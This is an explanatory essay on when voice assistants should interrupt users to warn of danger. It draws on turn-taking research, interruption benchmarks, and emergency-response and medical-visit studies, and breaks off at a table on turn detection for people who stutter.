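# Should a Voice Assistant Interrupt Its User in an Emergency?

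## How voice assistants decide when to speak

A voice assistant is a computer program that listens to a person's speech and answers aloud. People use them to get help while their hands are busy, to practise a language or to book a table by phone. According to OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week. Usually, the assistant waits for the user to finish talking before it answers.

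Waiting for the user to finish speaking does little harm when the subject is a restaurant booking. But a user might be chatting to the assistant while cleaning a bathroom. The user mentions putting bleach in a bucket, then pouring in an acid descaler, and goes on to talk about the state of the taps. Bleach mixed with acid gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. Once the user says "descaler", the assistant has enough information to warn them, but they are still mid-sentence. Designers have to decide whether the assistant should interrupt at that moment and, more generally, when, if ever, an assistant should interrupt someone to prevent harm.

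### Turns, gaps and overlaps

In linguistics, a turn is the stretch of talk one speaker produces before another takes over, including any pauses within it. The floor is the right to speak at a given moment. Much of what linguists know about how people pass the floor goes back to a 1974 paper by Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, which Levinson and Torreira (2015) review and defend in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. On that account, speakers build turns out of units such as clauses, and the floor can pass to someone else at the end of each unit. If the speaker has picked somebody, by name or with a look, that person should start. If not, whoever starts first gets the floor, and if nobody starts, the speaker may continue. These rules don't give a listener the right to start in the middle of a unit.

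A pause is a silence within one speaker's turn, and a gap is a silence between two speakers' turns. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoid talking at once and keep gaps short. The average gap in each language was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. According to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, that mean was 208 milliseconds for answers to yes-or-no questions, with Japanese speakers the fastest at about 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers the slowest at about 469. The typical gap may be even shorter, since *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites a later study of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds.

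A fifth of a second is too short for anyone to hear a silence, conclude that the other person has finished, and think of something to say. Levinson and Torreira estimate that a speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare a single new word. People must therefore predict where a turn will end and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking. A long silence is also poor evidence that a turn has ended, which is a problem for a machine that relies on silence. When a speaker pauses and then continues, the silence is on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the silence before somebody else takes over.

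People also talk at the same time, which linguists call overlap. In some 38 hours of English telephone conversation that Levinson and Torreira analysed, both parties were speaking for 3.8% of the time. Of 200 overlaps they examined by hand, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mhm", that shows listening and leaves the floor with the speaker. Most overlap in ordinary conversation is therefore not an attempt to take the floor, and a company's claim that its assistant can talk while the user talks doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant can interrupt.

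### Three generations of voice system

In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI divides its voice products into three generations. The first, the original ChatGPT Voice, was a chain of three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a large language model (the kind of system that writes ChatGPT's replies) wrote an answer, and a third read the answer aloud. The chain lost information at each step and answered slowly. The second generation, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model and answered faster, but it was still turn-based, meaning that it waited for the user's turn to end before responding.

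In both generations, a small separate model called a turn detector judged when the user's turn had ended. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the assistant cut the user off if the detector guessed too soon and felt sluggish if it guessed too late, and that the large model could not start work until the detector had guessed. The simplest detectors time the silence. *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*, part of the documentation for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, gives a default of 500 milliseconds, more than twice the typical human gap, and notes that at shorter settings the model "may jump in on short pauses". Developers can instead choose a detector that, according to OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, uses the user's words to judge whether the utterance seems complete. Both kinds of detector test only whether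 the user has finished, not whether there is a reason to speak sooner.

The third generation, GPT-Live, is a full-duplex system, which means it listens and speaks at the same time. Audio streams continuously into the voice model without passing through a turn detector, and many times a second the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. OpenAI does not give the exact rate. For comparison, Moshi, an open model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, works in steps of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 steps a second, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

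Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live uses a fast path only to carry audio between the user's device and the voice model. Web searches and harder reasoning go to a second, larger model (GPT-5.5 at launch), which works in the background while the voice model continues the conversation. The server opens a session with the larger model as soon as the call begins and loads the conversation so far, which saves time when the first question arrives. If the larger model is slow, its answer comes late, but the audio continues. When a long conversation outgrows the voice model's memory, the system keeps running while it prepares a second copy of the model with a condensed history. It then runs both copies briefly before switching to the new one.

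The two engineers do not discuss how this division of labour affects the user with the bucket. If the voice model does not itself recognise that bleach and descaler are dangerous together, it has to pass the question to the larger model. That round trip adds to the latency, the delay between the words that reveal a danger and the start of the assistant's speech.

A turn-based system cannot interrupt on purpose because its large model, the part that could recognize the danger of mixing bleach with acid, does not start working until the detector signals that the user's turn is over. If such a system speaks over somebody, the detector has wrongly signaled the end of the turn. A full-duplex system receives the user's words as they are spoken and can start to speak in response to them.

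The account of three generations describes the history of one company's product, however, and slightly oversimplifies the field as a whole. Lu and colleagues sort systems by where the decision to speak is made: in a module outside the language model, in a small predictor that reads the model's internal state, or in the model's own output. Google Duplex, which telephoned hair salons and restaurants in 2018, was a chain of modules, and Lu and colleagues count it as full-duplex. FastTurn, a module from 2026, reads a partial transcript while the user is still talking and can reach its decision before the user finishes. A chain of separate models could therefore also interrupt on purpose, provided that one of them processes the user's words as they arrive and can start the speech. It would be slower to respond, because in systems of this kind the voice starts roughly half a second after the trigger,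 even when the controlling module needs only a tenth of a second.

A survey by Lu and colleagues, which aims to map what more than a dozen systems do, describes a full-duplex system as having five states: idle, listening, speaking, waiting while the user hesitates, and a "dual" state in which both parties make sound. It lists eleven permitted transitions between them. From listening, the system can start speaking when the user's turn has ended, or wait when the user hesitates. It enters the dual state only when the user starts talking while the system is speaking. In none of the eleven transitions does the assistant deliberately interrupt a user mid-turn.

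Companies have instead worked on keeping voice assistants from interrupting users. OpenAI promises users that ChatGPT Voice now waits when they stop to think. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which accompanied the model's release to outside developers in September, reports that the language-teaching company Speak saw interruptions of its learners fall by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. The model also supports turn detection for developers who prefer explicit turns. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) uses "interrupt" to describe safeguards that break off the model's own response or end the call when the content looks unsafe. The card covers tests for harmful content and attempts by specialists to provoke bad behaviour, but it reports no test of whether the model will interrupt a user who is in danger.

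### One turn, six events

People use "interruption" for several events that call for quite different judgements, and the bathroom example helps distinguish them. The times here are invented. The user says "I'm doing the bathroom, so I've put some bleach in the bucket" from 0.0 to 3.4 seconds and pauses until 4.6. The user then says "and now I'm pouring in the acid descaler" until 7.1, and talks about limescale and visiting parents until 11.5. All of this is one turn. The danger becomes recognisable at 7.1 seconds, but a system that waits for half a second of silence after the turn ends cannot give its warning before 12.0 seconds.

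Each row below is a different way in which the scene could go, except that the barge-in follows on from the system interruption.

| Event | Who makes a sound, and when (seconds) | What happens to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Backchannel | Assistant: "Mhm", 2.0–2.3 | The user keeps it |
| Accidental cut-off | Assistant: "Good choice, bleach is great for bathrooms", 4.3–6.5; the user resumes at 4.6 and collides with it | The assistant takes it by mistake |
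| Plain alarm sound | Assistant: a loud tone, 7.3–8.3 | Nobody takes it; the user may stop or talk on |
| System interruption | Assistant: "Stop, don't pour that in, it makes chlorine gas", 7.5–10.3; the user falls silent at 8.2 | The assistant takes it on purpose |
| Barge-in | User, over that warning: "But I always do it like this", from 9.4; the assistant breaks off at 9.8 | The user takes it back |
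| Early turn entry | Assistant: the same warning, from 11.1; the user finishes at 11.5 | It passes to the assistant slightly ahead of time |

The silence timer causes the accidental cut-off. At 3.9 seconds, the user has been quiet for half a second, so the system treats the turn as finished, and its reply is ready at 4.3 seconds. To the user, this may feel much like the system interruption three seconds later, since both times a voice starts before the user has given up the turn. The causes differ, though, because at 4.3 seconds the user has not yet mentioned the descaler and there is nothing to warn about.

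Early turn entry, or starting to speak just before the other person finishes, is hardly an interruption. In the telephone conversations that Levinson and Torreira measured, 30% of changes of speaker involved some overlap, and three quarters of those overlaps lasted less than 0.37 seconds. Listeners who can tell how a sentence will end often start speaking during its last syllables. In the bathroom example, though, an early entry at 11.1 seconds comes four seconds after the danger was clear, so a system that has learned to enter early has not thereby learned to interrupt.

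An alarm sound needs only a trigger and no understanding of conversation, but it leaves the user to work out what is wrong. Lu and colleagues use "barge-in" in its usual sense, to mean that the user speaks over the assistant, which should then fall silent within about 200 milliseconds. Some researchers also use the word when the assistant speaks over the user, which invites confusion because the two events require opposite behaviour from the assistant.

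### Two definitions of an interruption

Counting an assistant's interruptions requires a rule that a computer can apply to a recording. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases for comparing systems) include emergencies, but they define an interruption differently.

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXI*, go by who starts and who stops first. Suppose that a stretch of the user's speech runs from time *a*₁ to time *b*₁ and a stretch of the assistant's from *a*₂ to *b*₂. The assistant interrupts if it starts while the user is speaking:

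*a*₁ < *a*₂ < *b*₁

The interruption succeeds if the user stops speaking before the assistant does, so that *b*₁ < *b*₂. The system interruption in the table meets this condition because the user speaks from 4.6 to 8.2 and the assistant from 7.5 to 10.3.

*DUPLEXACT* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, counts speech as an interruption if the assistant says more than three words and starts at least 1.0 second before the user's utterance ends. It classes anything of three words or fewer as a backchannel, and a start within the last second as overlapping turn entry. In the bathroom example, the deadline is 10.5 seconds, so the warning at 7.5 seconds counts and the early entry at 11.1 seconds does not. Any start before the deadline counts, even one that comes before the danger is recognisable. The test set marks an ideal moment for interrupting, but the benchmark uses it only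 to report how early or late a system was.

The two rules score a very short warning differently. Suppose the assistant calls out only "Stop! Chlorine!" at 7.5 seconds, the user falls silent at 8.0, and the assistant finishes at 8.3. Under FLEXI's rule, this is a successful interruption because the assistant started while the user was speaking and the user stopped first. Under DuplexAct's rule, it is a backchannel rather than an interruption because it is only two words long. The shout alone therefore scores the same as silence under DuplexAct's rule, even though many people would want a friend in the room to do just that. A longer explanation immediately afterwards could still improve the score if it began before the deadline.

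FLEXI and DuplexAct also classify the accidental cut-off differently. The assistant's remark about bleach starts at 4.3, during the user's pause. FLEXI's formula applies to stretches of speech between silences, so the remark is not an interruption. Taken literally, the formula counts the user as the interrupter, because the user resumed at 4.6 while the assistant was talking. DuplexAct treats the user's utterance as a single interval from 0.0 to 11.5, pauses included, so the seven-word remark at 4.3 fully meets its requirement for an interruption.

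Both groups also assess what the assistant says, because a rule about timing cannot separate a useful warning from a mistake. For its emergency cases, FLEXI records the takeover rate, which is the share of cases in which the system takes the speaking turn, regardless of what it says. A language model separately scores the response from 0 to 5 on whether it recognised the emergency. Dong and colleagues add a second stage, in which a language model checks that the assistant named the specific risk and explained either why it is dangerous or what to do instead. The remark about bleach would fail both checks.

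Neither benchmark can measure whether a person obeys a warning. Ge and colleagues use synthetic speech for the user's side, as do Dong and colleagues in their interruption cases. When Dong and colleagues' software detects that the assistant has taken the floor, it stops playing the user's audio, so the simulated user always gives way. A real user might keep talking, or might put the bottle down at the first shouted word. A developer who trained an assistant to do well on the DuplexAct rule would have a reason to avoid warnings that short.

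## When waiting for the user to finish causes harm

FLEXI and DuplexAct score systems on whether they interrupt in an emergency, so both groups of researchers assume that interrupting is sometimes right, though they argue for this only briefly. Ge and colleagues concede that designers often avoid building systems that interrupt, but call the ability "vital in time-sensitive emergency contexts". In a paper from earlier the same year, *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025) grant that interrupting is often rude, but think a system should be able to do it when the stakes are high enough, for example to report "an impending problem in a nuclear facility". They draw this lesson from a system that plays a fast word game, not one used in emergencies.

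Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, give a more specific reason: the assistant has to speak before the user carries out the unsafe action. For *SHANKS*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interrupt students who make mistakes in mathematics, but they state that they are not claiming that interrupting people is good, and they leave the choice to companies and users.

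### Four tests for an emergency

A time-critical emergency is a situation in which serious harm grows within seconds or minutes and somebody can still reduce it by acting. A user who is about to board the wrong train is not in one, because the harm isn't serious enough. Damp that will rot a beam over several years doesn't qualify because the harm grows too slowly, and a crash that the user describes a day later doesn't qualify because nobody can now prevent it. A designer also has to consider whether the user already knows about the danger, because warning them would then cut them off without giving them any new information.

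Cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, easily passes the first three tests. According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cell injury begins 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops, and irreversible brain damage speeds up after about four minutes. A bystander can slow the damage with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing hard and repeatedly on the chest to keep some blood moving. For arrests that a bystander saw happen, *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports 30-day survival of 17.5% with bystander CPR and 5.0% without it. Some of that gap reflects differences between the patients, but after adjustment for patient and arrest factors, the odds of survival were still about twice as high with CPR.

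DuplexAct offers a wider range of cases. Dong and colleagues generated its safety scenes from five household categories and five driving categories:

| Household hazards | Driving hazards |
|---|---|
| Fire and cooking | Phone calls and texting |
| Chemicals and poisoning | Navigation and other controls |
| Carbon monoxide and burning fuel | Passengers |
| Falls and structural dangers | Eating, drinking or reaching for things |
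| Other acute risks in the home | Other distractions |

In all of them, the danger comes from something the user is doing or intends to do. That makes sense for a test built around the user's words, but it leaves no category for a medical emergency or a threat from outside, such as a break-in. The two columns also differ in what the user is likely to know. Somebody who mixes cleaning products may not know the chemistry, while a driver who is texting knows the relevant facts and has decided to carry on.

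### Hard cases

Five cases show where the tests become difficult to apply.

| Case | How fast harm grows | What would reduce it | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver typing an address | Seconds | Looking at the road | The act, but perhaps not the size of the risk |
| Carbon monoxide alarm in the background | Minutes | Leaving the building | Perhaps nothing, if the noise seems harmless |
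| User calmly listing stroke symptoms | Minutes | Calling an ambulance | The symptoms, but not what they mean |
| User already shouting for help | Depends on the danger | Depends on the danger | The danger, but perhaps not the remedy |
| Another person has collapsed | Minutes | Starting CPR | The collapse, but perhaps not its cause |

The driver is one of Dong and colleagues' examples. Brooke Adams, writing for the University of Utah, reports that drivers in a study there took an average of 40 seconds to enter a destination, longer than for any other task tested. Adams also cites earlier government research which found that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash. According to Consumer Reports, the Utah study tested 120 drivers aged 21 to 36 in 30 models of car. They drove at 25 miles an hour (40 km/h). AAA, the motoring organisation whose foundation commissioned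 the study, points out that a car at that speed covers the length of four football fields in 40 seconds.

The case seems to call for an interruption, but a voice also takes some of the driver's attention. Kennington and colleagues describe an in-car system that fell silent whenever the driver changed lane or speed and resumed once the driving was steady. This system was safer than one that kept talking. An assistant that starts speaking while the driver is swerving could therefore add to the danger it is warning about.

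The user may say nothing that hints at the carbon monoxide alarm, so the assistant has to notice the sound behind the speech and judge whether the user has understood it. The fact that the user keeps talking is poor evidence of understanding, because the gas itself causes confusion. Dong and colleagues also give systems credit for ignoring unrelated background voices. A designer who aims for that credit has to make sure the assistant still responds to an alarm, or to somebody shouting "fire" in the next room.

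An assistant has little reason to interrupt a user who is calmly listing stroke symptoms, even though the situation meets every test. A stroke damages the brain minute by minute, so the user needs an ambulance soon, but listening for another ten seconds does little harm. The user may also go on to say when the symptoms began, which doctors need to know when they choose a treatment.

Someone shouting for help already knows there is an emergency, but may need to be told what to do. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, analysed 200 recorded calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service. Callers who said they did not know how to give CPR took a median of 127 seconds to begin after the instruction, compared with 49 seconds for the others. Only about 16 callers said this, so the size of the difference is uncertain.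 The result suggests that an assistant might help by interrupting with the next step, even when a warning alone would be useless. Users who talk about suicide usually know of the danger too, but in their case who may set the rule matters more than a delay of seconds.

Danger to someone else must also count. A person in cardiac arrest cannot speak, so the user is always a bystander, and a definition limited to the user's own safety would exclude one of the clearest medical cases. Both bystanders and professionals miss cardiac arrests. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised during the first emergency call, and that researchers are exploring the use of smart speakers to detect them.

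### How much harm fits into one turn

The safety case for interrupting has four premises: some harms grow substantially while the user is still speaking, the assistant can know about the danger before the user finishes, speaking over the user is faster than any alternative, and the user will hear the warning and act on it. If any of these is false in a given case, the assistant may as well wait.

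The obvious objection to the premise about growing harm is that most turns are short, so that waiting costs only a few seconds. How many seconds can be worked out. Let *r* be the speech that the user has left once the danger is recognisable, *d* the system's usual delay in answering after a turn, and *i* its delay in interrupting. An interruption then brings the warning forward by

*g* = *r* + *d* − *i*

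In the bathroom example, the user had 4.4 seconds of speech left, the usual delay was 0.5 seconds, and the interruption took 0.4 seconds to start. Interrupting therefore gives the warning 4.5 seconds sooner, at 7.5 seconds instead of 12.0.

Half a second is a generous assumption for the usual delay. Ge and colleagues measured average delays of 0.7 seconds for Moshi, 1.1 for Freeze-Omni, 1.7 for Google's Gemini and 4.9 for VITA-1.5. Moshi's average is low partly because Moshi often started speaking before the user had finished. In September 2026, Dong and colleagues tested four commercial models and found that their median times to speak again after a user interrupted them ranged from about 2.5 to 3.2 seconds. Three seconds is therefore a reasonable round figure for *d*.

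The length of the user's turn makes a larger difference. Clips in the group of DuplexAct tests that includes interruptions average 8.8 seconds, though this average also covers clips made for other purposes. Chiang and colleagues' simulated students, who read out a school mathematics problem and then talk through their solution, speak for about 49 seconds. The monologues that Peng and colleagues wrote have a median length of 50 seconds. These examples represent two plausible uses, a short remark and a running commentary from someone busy with a task, but none is a sample of how people really talk to assistants.

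Suppose the danger becomes clear four seconds into the user's turn and the system can interrupt instantly, which is the assumption most favourable to interrupting.

| | 9-second turn | 49-second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Speech left once the danger is clear | 5 s | 45 s |
| Usual response delay | 3 s | 3 s |
| Most that an interruption can gain | 8 s | 48 s |
| Chance of survival lost in untreated cardiac arrest | about 1.3% | about 8% |
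| Distance covered at 100 km/h | about 222 m | about 1,330 m |

The survival figures assume that each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, a rule of thumb cited by both Merschel (2023), in *11 things to know to save a life with CPR*, and Farquharson and colleagues. Spread evenly over the minute, that is about 0.17% per second. If 17.5% of patients would otherwise survive, a gain of eight seconds saves about one extra person in 430 arrests, and a gain of 48 seconds about one in 70. Neither source makes clear whether the 10% is a share of the remaining chance, as assumed here, or ten percentage points. If it means percentage points, the benefit is nearly six times as large. The calculation also assumes that a warning eight seconds earlier leads to CPR eight seconds earlier.

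Even so, other delays in an emergency call are much longer. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports that dispatchers took a median of 113 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, against a goal of under 60. The first chest compression came at a median of 214 seconds. Meeting the recognition goal would save more time than interrupting a 49-second turn.

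A moving car is different because at 100 km/h it travels almost 28 metres every second. A driver who looks down for two seconds covers 56 metres and, according to the research Adams cites, doubles the risk of a crash. Distance is only a rough measure of harm, since a lapse on an empty road often causes no crash and drivers glance up while they type. But if the driver in the short turn starts typing as soon as they mention it, an assistant that waits lets eight of the 40 seconds pass before it warns them. In the long turn, the driver finishes typing before the assistant speaks, so the warning comes too late to help.

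Interrupting a turn of about nine seconds therefore gains little unless the harm grows very fast. Even in cardiac arrest, which doctors treat as extremely urgent, the harm doesn't grow fast enough for eight seconds to matter much.

A rate is a poor measure of harm that happens all at once, however. Suppose the user in the bathroom had said that they were *about* to pour in the descaler. Warning them at 7.5 seconds instead of 12.0 could prevent the whole accident if they would otherwise have poured it during those four and a half seconds. The earlier warning makes no difference if they pour before 7.5 seconds, when both warnings are too late, or wait until the end of the turn, when both are in time. This is the best reply to the objection that turns are short, and it fits Peng and colleagues' point that a warning has to come before the act. It applies most clearly to people who describe what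 they are doing while they do it.

### Knowing before the turn ends

The table leaves out the time the assistant takes to recognise danger. Chiang and colleagues' results give some idea of how long that is. Their method, SHANKS, divides the user's speech into four-second chunks. While the user speaks one chunk, the model reasons silently about all the earlier ones and can decide to interrupt. Its reasoning is therefore always at least four seconds behind the user.

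The main version interrupted 85% of the flawed solutions, on average 5.1 seconds after the first mistake. If an assistant took that long to react to a hazard, the gain would fall from eight seconds to about three in the nine-second turn, but would still be 43 seconds in the 49-second turn. With three-second chunks, the average delay dropped to 1.6 seconds, but the model also interrupted 41% of the correct solutions instead of 31%. With five-second chunks, the delay rose to 8.2 seconds, so in the short turn the user would hear the warning sooner from an assistant that waited for them to finish. These averages include some interruptions that came before the mistake, which makes the system look faster than it was. However, an assistant might react faster to a hazard than to a mistake in arithmetic, because checking arithmetic takes several steps of reasoning, while a model that has learned about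 bleach and acid might need only those two words.

A sceptic can reply that the end of a sentence often changes its meaning. "I was going to pour in the descaler" may continue with "but then I read the label", and an assistant that interrupts after the first half has warned somebody who had already avoided the danger. How sure the assistant must be before it speaks depends on how much harm would come from interrupting needlessly or waiting too long. The premise requires only that some dangers become clear enough before the user finishes speaking.

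Existing voice models may fail to warn a user of danger even when they can speak without interrupting. Peng and colleagues tested two open models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, by leaving ten seconds of silence after a user described an imminent dangerous action. Only 4% of Moshi's replies and 7% of PersonaPlex's contained a warning. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models failed to detect the danger or detected it but talked about something else.

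*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* provides more encouraging evidence from a narrower system, a program that listened to emergency calls in a randomised trial. The program flagged cardiac arrests after 83 seconds on average, while the dispatchers who received its alerts took 103 seconds. It had to detect only one type of emergency, which the caller was already reporting, and that is much easier than picking out a hazard in a conversation about limescale.

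Kennington and colleagues' nuclear facility avoids most of this difficulty, because the assistant would presumably learn of the problem from instruments rather than infer it from an unfinished sentence. The operator may be talking about something else and may have no other way of knowing about the problem. The premise is most secure when the information comes from outside the conversation.

### Whether speaking over the user is the fastest help

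Instead of interrupting at once or waiting for the end of the turn, an assistant could wait for the next pause. In the synthetic speech that Peng and colleagues used, sentences typically ended with about 0.88 seconds of silence, long enough for a quick system to start a warning. A person who talks for 49 seconds will normally pause many times, so waiting only for the first pause would save most of the 48 seconds without talking over anybody.

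This objection substantially reduces the benefit of talking over the user, especially in long turns, where interrupting had seemed most valuable. But the assistant must still decide whether to interrupt. A user who has only paused for breath will probably start speaking again during the warning. The assistant must then keep talking, so it needs a reason to speak beyond the user's silence. A designer also can't count on the user pausing before tipping the bottle.

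Machines can also help without speaking. An alarm tone can start as quickly as a voice, and a cooker with an automatic cut-off doesn't need speech. Where such a device can remove the danger directly, it is likely to be faster than any warning, because nobody has to understand it first. But a phone assistant can't control a bottle of descaler, and the user can't learn from a tone which bottle to put down. The claim that speech is fastest holds only when nobody but the user can act and the user needs words to know how.

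### Whether the user will hear and act

Evidence from emergency calls suggests that people may not act promptly on what they hear. The callers studied by Farquharson and colleagues had asked for help and had a trained person on the line, yet they took a median of 40 seconds to lay the patient flat and 50 seconds to begin CPR after being told to do each. The median time from the call-handler identifying the cardiac arrest to the first compression was 151 seconds. Nearly half the calls involved a communication problem, such as a distorted line or a caller who had to put the phone down to follow the instructions. A gain of eight seconds could easily be lost among delays of that size.

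The trial of machine alerts is also discouraging. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts did not measurably speed up recognition, which took 1.72 minutes with them and 1.70 without, even though the program identified the emergency about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did.

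Neither result transfers directly to a spoken warning in a kitchen or a car. The dispatchers were already looking for signs of cardiac arrest and found most cases unaided, so the alerts had little room to improve on them. The Scottish callers had to do something physically and emotionally hard. Those who worried the patient was too heavy took a median of 136 seconds to lay the patient flat, compared with 33 seconds for the rest, and fear of doing harm also slowed people down. Most of the hazards in DuplexAct only require the user to stop pouring, step back or look up at the road.

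There is also some evidence that people yield to a machine that interrupts them. Kennington and colleagues cite an experiment in which users spoke more briefly after the system had interrupted them. But this finding is only about how long people talk, and a user can stop talking and still continue a dangerous action.

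## What a user loses by being cut off

An interrupted user loses part of what they were saying, even when they hear the warning and obey it. In the bathroom example, the user loses 3.3 seconds of talk about limescale and visiting parents. Few people would miss that, but another user might lose an important remark.

The most obvious loss is the information the user didn't get to say. The user can also lose their train of thought, since a warning about poisonous gas leaves little attention for finishing a sentence. A single interruption can cause either loss, and it can also make the user feel overruled by a machine, probably most of all when they already know the risk, as the texting driver does.

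A single interruption can irritate a user, but irritation does more damage as it builds into distrust. Some users eventually stop using voice assistants altogether. Time-critical emergencies are rare, so justified interruptions alone would seldom make anyone quit. Accidental cut-offs, which can happen several times a day, and repeated false alarms are more likely causes.

### What patients leave unsaid

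The best-known evidence on interrupted speakers comes from medical visits. In 1984, Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel published an analysis of 74 visits to an inner-city practice. Doctors typically changed the subject after the patient's first complaint, on average 18 seconds after the patient began speaking. In the 52 visits where this happened, only one patient went back to the list of complaints and finished it.

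Trainee doctors conducted four-fifths of those visits, which might explain the haste. In *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (1999), Marvel, Epstein and colleagues, including Beckman, therefore repeated the analysis on 264 visits to 29 experienced family doctors. They counted a patient's opening statement as complete only if the patient said it was, asked the doctor a question about the problem, or answered no to a question like "Anything else?"

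The experienced doctors did little better. They asked about the patient's concerns in 199 visits, but patients completed their statements in only 74. The doctors first redirected patients after an average of 23.1 seconds. A third of the redirected patients went on to mention something further, but only 8% reached the end of what they had to say. Letting patients finish would have added little time, since those who finished took about six seconds longer than the others and their visits were not noticeably longer.

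The evidence is less clear on whether the redirected patients had anything important left to say. Marvel and colleagues found that new problems came up late in 22.7% of visits with an incomplete opening statement and 15.8% of visits with a complete one. Patients who finished their statements raised 1.30 concerns on average, and the others raised 1.17. Both differences could be due to chance. Late problems were clearly more common when the doctor never asked about the patient's concerns (34.9% of visits) than when the doctor did (14.9%).

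*Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) reported an even shorter time to interruption. The researchers analysed recordings of 112 visits, mostly from trials in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Doctors asked about the patient's concerns in 40 visits and interrupted the patient in 27 of those, after a median of 11 seconds. The 13 patients who weren't interrupted took a median of six seconds to state their concerns.

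The six-second figure is disputed. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) called the interpretation of the data self-contradictory, because if patients need only six seconds, at least half should already have stated their concern when the doctor interrupts at 11. However, the six-second median comes only from patients who were not interrupted, while 11 seconds is the median for those who were. Someone who finishes in six seconds gives the doctor little time to interrupt, so short statements are more common in the uninterrupted group. Singh Ospina and colleagues suggest that many of these patients had no concerns. They also cite earlier research in which patients who could talk freely took 92 seconds on average.

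Another cited study compared patients' and doctors' views of the patient's problems after 70 visits. Doctors who had interrupted correctly identified 82.4% of the problems, and doctors who had let the patient finish identified 84.6%, which is not a significant difference. Doctors who had not asked about the patient's problems identified only 59.2%.

These results weaken the claim that interruptions routinely cause doctors to lose information. Patients rarely return to an unfinished list, but their doctors seem to learn most of what they need anyway. However, a doctor has the rest of the visit to catch up, about 15 minutes in Marvel and colleagues' recordings. An assistant that interrupts because somebody has collapsed may have less than a minute to learn what it missed.

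### Interruptions that help the speaker

The counts also depend on a broad definition of interruption. If a patient mentions chest pain and the doctor asks "When does the chest pain come?", both Marvel and colleagues and Singh Ospina and colleagues count the question as an interruption when it leaves the patient's statement incomplete. Closed questions like this made up 59% of the interruptions in the 2018 study. Even "Tell me more about the leg pain" can count. Marvel and colleagues concede that this is a weakness, because some doctors asked such a question and then went back to "Anything else?"

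Larry Mauksch, who teaches family medicine at the University of Washington, disagrees with the lesson medical schools drew from the 1984 study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Academic asks*, doctors have since learned to resist the urge to interrupt, but Mauksch thinks some interruptions improve care and help doctors and patients use their time better.

In *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues call an interruption cooperative if it preserves the content and flow of the conversation, as when a patient is describing a balance problem and the doctor asks how long it lasts. An intrusive interruption changes the subject or otherwise breaks the flow. In 84 consultations with Dutch family doctors, the researchers found 2,405 interruptions, of which 82.9% were cooperative and 12.6% intrusive. They could not classify the rest. They excluded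 backchannels such as "mhm", so these do not explain the high share of cooperative interruptions.

The patients made more than half of the interruptions, and theirs were more often intrusive than the doctors'. *Reconceptualizing interruptions in physician-patient interviews* (Li, Krysko and colleagues, 2004) had found doctors more intrusive than patients in 30 interviews. The two studies differ in size and setting, so neither settles how doctors in general behave. In both, a simple count of interruptions would mix helpful ones with rude ones.

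The finding that most interruptions are cooperative is weak evidence of how users would take an emergency warning from a voice assistant. If a user is talking about limescale and the assistant interrupts to warn them about chlorine, it changes the subject and tells them to stop what they are doing. That would almost certainly be intrusive by Plug and colleagues' definition, so the danger has to justify the warning.

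### Who gets cut off most

Voice assistants accidentally cut off some users much more often than others. The clearest measurements come from a 2023 Apple study, *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues), which tested a turn detector on people who stutter. The detector used the user's silence and words to estimate how likely it was that they had finished, and stopped listening once the estimate passed a threshold. Apple's engineers had set that threshold so that the detector cut off 3% of utterances from the general population.

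At the same setting, it cut off 23.8% of utterances by 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter. For seven of them, it cut off more than half. Somebody who gives ten commands a day would lose about one every three days at the general rate, but more than two a day at the higher rate. The main cause seems to be blocks, when the speaker tries to produce a sound and nothing comes out. People who blocked more often were cut off more often, which makes sense if the system uses silence to detect the end of a turn.

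Lea and colleagues then raised the threshold to suit speakers with different degrees of stuttering. Each new setting let more people finish, but also made the system slower to notice that they had finished:

| Threshold chosen for | Utterances cut off | Median delay after the user finishes | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
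| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

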